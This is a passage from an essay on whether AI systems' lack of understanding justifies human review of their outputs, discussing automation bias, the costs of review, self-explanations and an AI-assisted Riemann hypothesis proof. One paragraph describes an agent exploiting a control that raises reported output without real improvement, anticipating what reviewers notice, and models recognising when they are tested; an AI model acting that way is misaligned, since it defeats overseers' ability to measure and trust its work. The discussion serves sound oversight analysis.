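If understanding requires consciousness, a lack of understanding is not in itself a reason to check AI outputs. Searle's room lacks understanding in this sense, yet its answers are perfect. This is also the sense in which the claim that AI lacks understanding is easiest to defend, since few researchers think current models are conscious. The Bar Council's qualification "in the way humans do" causes a similar problem. A pocket calculator doesn't add in the way humans do either, but that doesn't mean an accountant must redo its sums.

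The argument works only if the model lacks something that affects its answers, such as a grasp of what would follow from a change or of what matters to the person asking. Current models have only some of this understanding. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could repair many of Chen and colleagues' simulated systems, but almost none with two causes or a harmed subgroup. These failures are a good reason to check its diagnosis of a patient who may have several illnesses, but they have little bearing on whether to check its summary of a meeting.

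The UK Government's statement that AI systems lack reasoning is too broad for the same reason. GPT-5.5, for instance, did much better on CLadder's counterfactual questions when it reasoned step by step. A rule based on that statement becomes harder to defend with each new model, even if checking AI outputs remains sensible.

### Do models know when they are wrong?

Richens and Everitt's theorems support part of the second premise. In almost all the tasks they cover, a system with a badly wrong causal model must make bad decisions after at least some changes to its environment. But the theorems don't establish how many such changes there are, or whether any will happen where people use the system. For example, none of these changes may ever happen where a program is used to sort letters by postcode.

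Whether a system can recognise its own mistakes is a separate question from whether it understands causes. A simple program with no causal model can warn that a reading is outside the range of its training data, and a doctor who understands a disease well may still be overconfident. When the New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had invented was real, it said the case was in the leading legal databases. That was an early model, and the newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested sometimes caught their own errors but also overlooked serious ones.

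How much people have to check depends partly on how well a model can flag its own mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If it flags 100 answers as doubtful and these include 40 of the wrong ones, a careful reviewer can find 40 mistakes by reading a tenth of the output. If the flags are unrelated to the mistakes, reading the 100 flagged answers will find about five. A model that is often wrong but reliably flags its mistakes might therefore need less review than one that is wrong less often but can't flag them.

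### When is a check worth making?

Even if a model makes mistakes that it can't detect, it doesn't follow that somebody must read everything it writes. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a serious mistake, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch and correct it, and *L* the harm it would otherwise do. Leaving aside any good answers that the reviewer spoils, a review is worth making if

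*p* × *c* × *L* > cost of the review.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a recommended drug dose has a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake that would do £50,000 of harm, and that a reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes. Each review then prevents £150 of harm on average and is well worth £10 of a pharmacist's time. A translated menu might be ten times as likely to contain a mistake, but if the mistake would do only £20 of harm, each review prevents about 60 pence of harm on average.

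The model's understanding affects this calculation mainly through *p*. If people have already measured *p*, one might think they can forget about understanding altogether.

### Trusting instruments that understand nothing

Doctors rely on thermometers and blood tests, even though these tools don't understand illness. Medical Protection's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* advises doctors to check for external validation of an AI product and to question its results as they would "any investigation result". On this view, people can trust a system if it passes tests. If it makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 cases.

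This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks understanding is necessary for trust. However, the figure holds only for cases like those in the test. Imagine a program that recommends the wrong dose for 1% of patients with healthy kidneys and 30% of patients with kidney disease. If 2% of the patients in the test had kidney disease, its error rate there would be

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1.6%.

On a ward where 40% of patients have kidney disease, the same program would be wrong in

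0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6% of cases.

The program hasn't changed. We can predict the new error rate because we know which difference between patients matters, and because the test included enough patients of each kind. The calculation has the same form as the one for prayer and rain, and the same weakness, which is that we can't learn from the records that we should adjust for kidney disease. If the ward also uses a new drug that interacts with the old one, the 1% and 30% may be wrong.

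People can often work out when test results for an ordinary instrument will stop applying. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so anyone who knows this can predict, without testing one there, that a mercury thermometer will fail in a severe Siberian winter. The thermometer understands nothing, but people can make this prediction because they understand how it works. Nobody yet understands a large language model nearly as well, so a user who takes one into new conditions has to rely on the model's own understanding of what has changed or test it again.

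Wide experience can make up for a great deal of ignorance. As a defender of testing could point out, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. And understanding how a drug works doesn't make it safe to stop looking for harms. Scientists already knew how aspirin relieved pain by the early 1980s, when researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections. That knowledge hadn't revealed the danger, which researchers found by comparing sick children with others.

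The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for two precautions. Hospitals should keep monitoring AI systems, because their performance can drift when they are used on new kinds of patient or when medical practice changes, and a physician should review every output before it affects a patient's care. These precautions catch different faults. For example, a doctor who read one reassuring result from the sepsis program that relied on antibiotic prescriptions could not have seen the flaw, but someone who compared many results with what later happened to the patients, or who looked at the program's list of inputs, could have found it.

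### Reasons that would remain if models understood

When a system causes harm, someone has to be accountable for it. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* don't allow AI tools to be authors, because authorship involves responsibilities that only humans can hold. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that current AI systems can't be held responsible, and that calling them "autonomous" hides the people who should be. For example, if an agent deletes a company's live database, there are people who chose its permissions, designed its training and approved its use.

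This is a good reason to make particular people responsible for a system, but they needn't read every output. A bus company is responsible for its brakes but doesn't inspect them every time a driver uses them. Medsker and Virmani also point out that agents can act faster than people can intervene, so the permissions they are given may matter more than any later review. The UK Government's playbook says that nobody can review a chatbot's replies in real time, and calls for controls at other stages, such as testing before release and a way for users to report problems. Accountability does require a person to check an output when they vouch for it, as a barrister does by submitting an argument to a court.

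The World Medical Association says patients must have access to understandable explanations of how AI contributes to their care, and must be able to dispute its recommendations. A patient who has been refused treatment wants the reasons that actually determined the refusal, but language models can give convincing explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. The patient therefore needs a human reviewer who has worked through the case and has the power to change the decision, not one who merely signs off on the result. If researchers could one day confirm that a model's stated reasons were its real ones, the model could supply the explanation, though people might still want a human to hear their appeal.

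A system can understand a situation very well and use that understanding for something its users don't want. In some of Chen and colleagues' simulated systems, one control raised the reported output without improving anything that mattered. An agent that had a perfect causal model and was rewarded for the reported output would use that control. It might also be good at predicting what a reviewer would notice. Better understanding makes ordinary mistakes less common but makes this problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so testing may not reveal the problem. Reading each output is a weak defence against such a system, because the outputs would look good. It would help more to measure the true objective separately, limit what the system can do, and keep the ability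 to stop it.

### Which outputs most need review?

A lack of understanding can help people decide which AI outputs to check first, but it doesn't show that they must check all of them. The philosophers' accounts of understanding suggest different priorities.

| Account of understanding | Outputs to check first |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes (Grimm) | Advice to change something, especially if nobody has tried the change before |
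| Ability (Hills) | Answers about cases unlike those on which people have tested the system |
| Correct explanation (Khalifa, Strevens) | Explanations that someone will use to decide what to do next |
| Connections (Kvanvig) | Long outputs whose parts have to agree, such as a treatment plan for several illnesses |
| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | Answers that change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning |
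| Intelligible theory (de Regt and Dieks) | Exact figures that the system can't support with a rough estimate |
| Good answers within a scope (Leyton-Brown and Shoham) | Anything outside the tested scope |

If an AI system lacks contextual understanding, people also have reason to check answers that depend on facts nobody wrote down, such as how long the ambulance takes when the river is high. Bender and Koller's argument would be a reason to check advice about physical objects more carefully than computer code that the model can run. Searle's account gives no reason to check some outputs more than others, since he holds that a program doesn't understand even its best answers.

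The priorities often coincide. A proposal to give a new combination of drugs to a patient with three illnesses would be near the top of most of these lists. They differ more over cases like the greenhouse, where an agent may find a fix that works but give the wrong explanation for it. A grower who only wants to restore this year's yield can measure the result without checking the explanation. If she plans to rely on that explanation when she builds a second greenhouse, she should have someone check it first.

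## Can a human checker supply the understanding a model lacks?

A person who understands a subject well can still miss a machine's mistake in it. The argument for human review assumes that reviewers will use what they know. In experiments, automation bias often leads people to accept a wrong answer they could have corrected.

### Deferring to a wrong answer

Linda Skitka and co-authors published an early experiment on this in 1999. Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some also had a program that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the program was occasionally wrong. Students with the program responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the program's recommendation, students followed the program about 65% of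 the time.

Experts do this too. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and co-authors had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
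| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and co-authors, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others, who had good advice, scored 84.9%. The gap shows that the doctors often failed to make up for the errors, even after training. It doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none, because no group worked without advice. The model they used is now outdated, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors. Better models might even make the problem worse, since people who have read many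 good answers have little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

### When review lowers accuracy

Reviewers also sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its good answers. Review then changes the share of right answers by

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*.

If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its mistakes raises accuracy by 4 percentage points. But if the same reviewer also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, that lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, for a net drop from 90% to 89.5%. With a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, the same rates would lower accuracy from 99% to about 94%. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about overruling a model as it improves.

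This fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used systems much older than today's language models. In a 2024 trial with GPT-4, Ethan Goh and co-authors found that doctors diagnosed cases about equally well with and without the model, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

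A reviewer who misses most mistakes can still be worth paying for. In the earlier example of a drug dose with a 0.5% chance of a £50,000 mistake, a pharmacist who caught only 20% of the mistakes would prevent an average of £50 of harm per £10 review, as long as she rarely changed a correct dose to a wrong one.

Results also depend on how people and machines divide the work. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and co-authors reported in 2025, a program scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. Radiologists using the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without it. Using the program also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. The trial didn't test the program alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists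 added.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system seem acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who operates it.

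Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

The demand for evidence seems right. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but Skitka's students showed this bias even though they knew their program could be wrong. Green's first objection is less conclusive, because an average over many experiments doesn't show that oversight fails everywhere. An organisation can find out how well its reviewers do by planting mistakes and counting how many they catch. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage.

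### Do a model's explanations help?

A reviewer might ask the model to explain its answer. A good explanation should help the reviewer predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. The volunteers also made predictions after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

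With explanations, the share of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more in 700. An increase that small could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The volunteers did worst when the second question reversed an assumption of the first. One pair asked whether the king of France visited Berlin, then whether a president would visit if France had a president instead. On questions like this, the volunteers were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanation often didn't mention what had changed. Some explanations were persuasive but misleading. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and predicted wrongly.

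Hong and Roth conclude that explanations can help users understand a model's behaviour, but these results give that conclusion limited support. AI judges gained far more than people did from the same kind of explanation, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. But the judges could decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from explanations making them more willing to answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped a second model predict the first one's answers. So explanations seem to contain information about how a model will behave, even if people don't get much of it from a quick reading. A reviewer could ask a second model to interpret the explanation, but would then have to decide whether to trust that model.

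A reviewer who gains confidence but hardly any accuracy is worse off. In Vaccaro's review, showing people explanations made no significant difference to how well they worked with AI.

### A proof that people checked before they understood it

In November 2026, mathematicians confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody yet understood the proof. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It implies that a standard formula for counting the primes up to a given number is never off by much more than the square root of that number. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step in a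 formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that people normally use a computer to check the proof because there are so many steps.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the check took about a day and had four parts:

1. Experts had already made sure that the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, says what mathematicians mean by it.
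2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independently written programs checked the logic. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Only the first part takes any knowledge of number theory, and nobody had to follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In a sense the mathematicians knew less than the boy whose house burned down, because he knew that the wiring was to blame. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He released no written version of the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one would have run to about 60,000 pages.

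Mathematicians began trying to understand the proof at once. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this proof last. He expected digesting it to take some time. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the second version was 265 pages long and appeared two days after the proof. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it doesn't prove, although the Lean proof is complete. By Krenn and colleagues' standard, Claude would show scientific understanding if it could transfer what it had found to a human expert, and the guide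 was at most a start on that transfer.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one. Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression should be applied carefully here, because the shortest version of an argument isn't always the easiest to grasp.

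Some philosophers think the mathematicians have lost something that traditional proofs provide. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a traditional proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it themselves. De Toffoli and Duede want proofs that mathematicians can understand and share. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations too.

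These are good reasons to keep working on the proof, but not to doubt the theorem. Someone who only needs the theorem can use it today. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand it, much as the grower needs the right explanation before she builds a second greenhouse. People can also start verifying and explaining a result at the same time. Anthropic describes an earlier number theory result that Claude wrote up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians studied it to understand what was new, while Claude and another staff member produced a version for Lean.

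A proof that people can read can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours several people had contacted Vakil about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

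A formal check also covers only what goes into it. Another OpenAI result, about the equations of fluid flow, came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two don't correspond, so Lean's acceptance of the code is no evidence for the written argument. Similarly, a blood test may confirm a model's diagnosis, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as confirming the reasons the model gave.

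### Sullivan on opaque models

A formal proof can settle a question about numbers, but it can't show whether a program that has learned to recognise a disease is responding to the disease itself. Emily Sullivan argues that people's understanding through an opaque model is limited mainly by a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, and less by its opacity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

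She compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One sorts pictures of moles into cancerous and harmless. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that skin cancer changes how a mole looks, so the network can help us understand which moles are dangerous and why. The other guessed people's sexual orientation from photos on a dating site. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face, but there was little evidence for that link. The network could equally have been using grooming or the way people hold a camera. Evidence about faces and hormones would help us more than seeing more of the network's calculations.

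Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that to explain something with a network, we also need to understand the network. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark partly supports them. People already had excellent evidence that horses look different from other animals, but that evidence didn't reveal that the classifier was relying on the watermark. Sullivan could answer that the watermark is a case of link uncertainty, because nobody had shown that the classifier's success depended on horses. Either way, people can get evidence of what a model's success depends on by looking inside it or by testing it on new pictures.

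This suggests that someone checking an AI output should spend less time on the model's explanation of itself and more on what connects the output to the case. For the sepsis program, the useful question was whether doctors prescribe antibiotics before or after they suspect sepsis.

### When review works

The reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the model. A doctor can examine the patient, and a barrister can look up the case. Having the information isn't enough, as the students with the gauges showed, so it helps to make people use it. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and co-authors found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to slow down and think, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's, though they tended to dislike the designs that helped most. When several automated systems pass decisions to one another, the reviewer may lack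 the information because nobody recorded it. Charles (2026), in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, warns that a court may have the same problem when it tries to work out which system caused an injury.

Review also takes time. A checker who has to approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the checker can do 80, and will probably catch more errors by checking the 80 riskiest outputs properly than by glancing at all 400. To choose those 80 well, the checker needs some idea of where the model is weak.

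The reviewer must also be able to reject the model's output. Most policies formally allow this, but an employee whose manager treats every override as a delay will soon stop overriding. If reviewers accept everything, either the model is nearly perfect or the reviews aren't working. Planting mistakes in the outputs they review would show which.

Review works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, even for someone who couldn't have solved it. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, because a checker could rely on it without understanding any of it. People can sometimes make other work easier to check by asking the model for sources they can look up, code with tests, or a prediction that will soon turn out right or wrong.

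Much of the work that people most want to check can't be verified with a quick test. If a model recommends a ten-year treatment plan for a patient with three illnesses, the reviewer has to think through much of the same problem to judge whether the model chose well. A second doctor who hasn't seen the model's answer may then be more useful than one who has.
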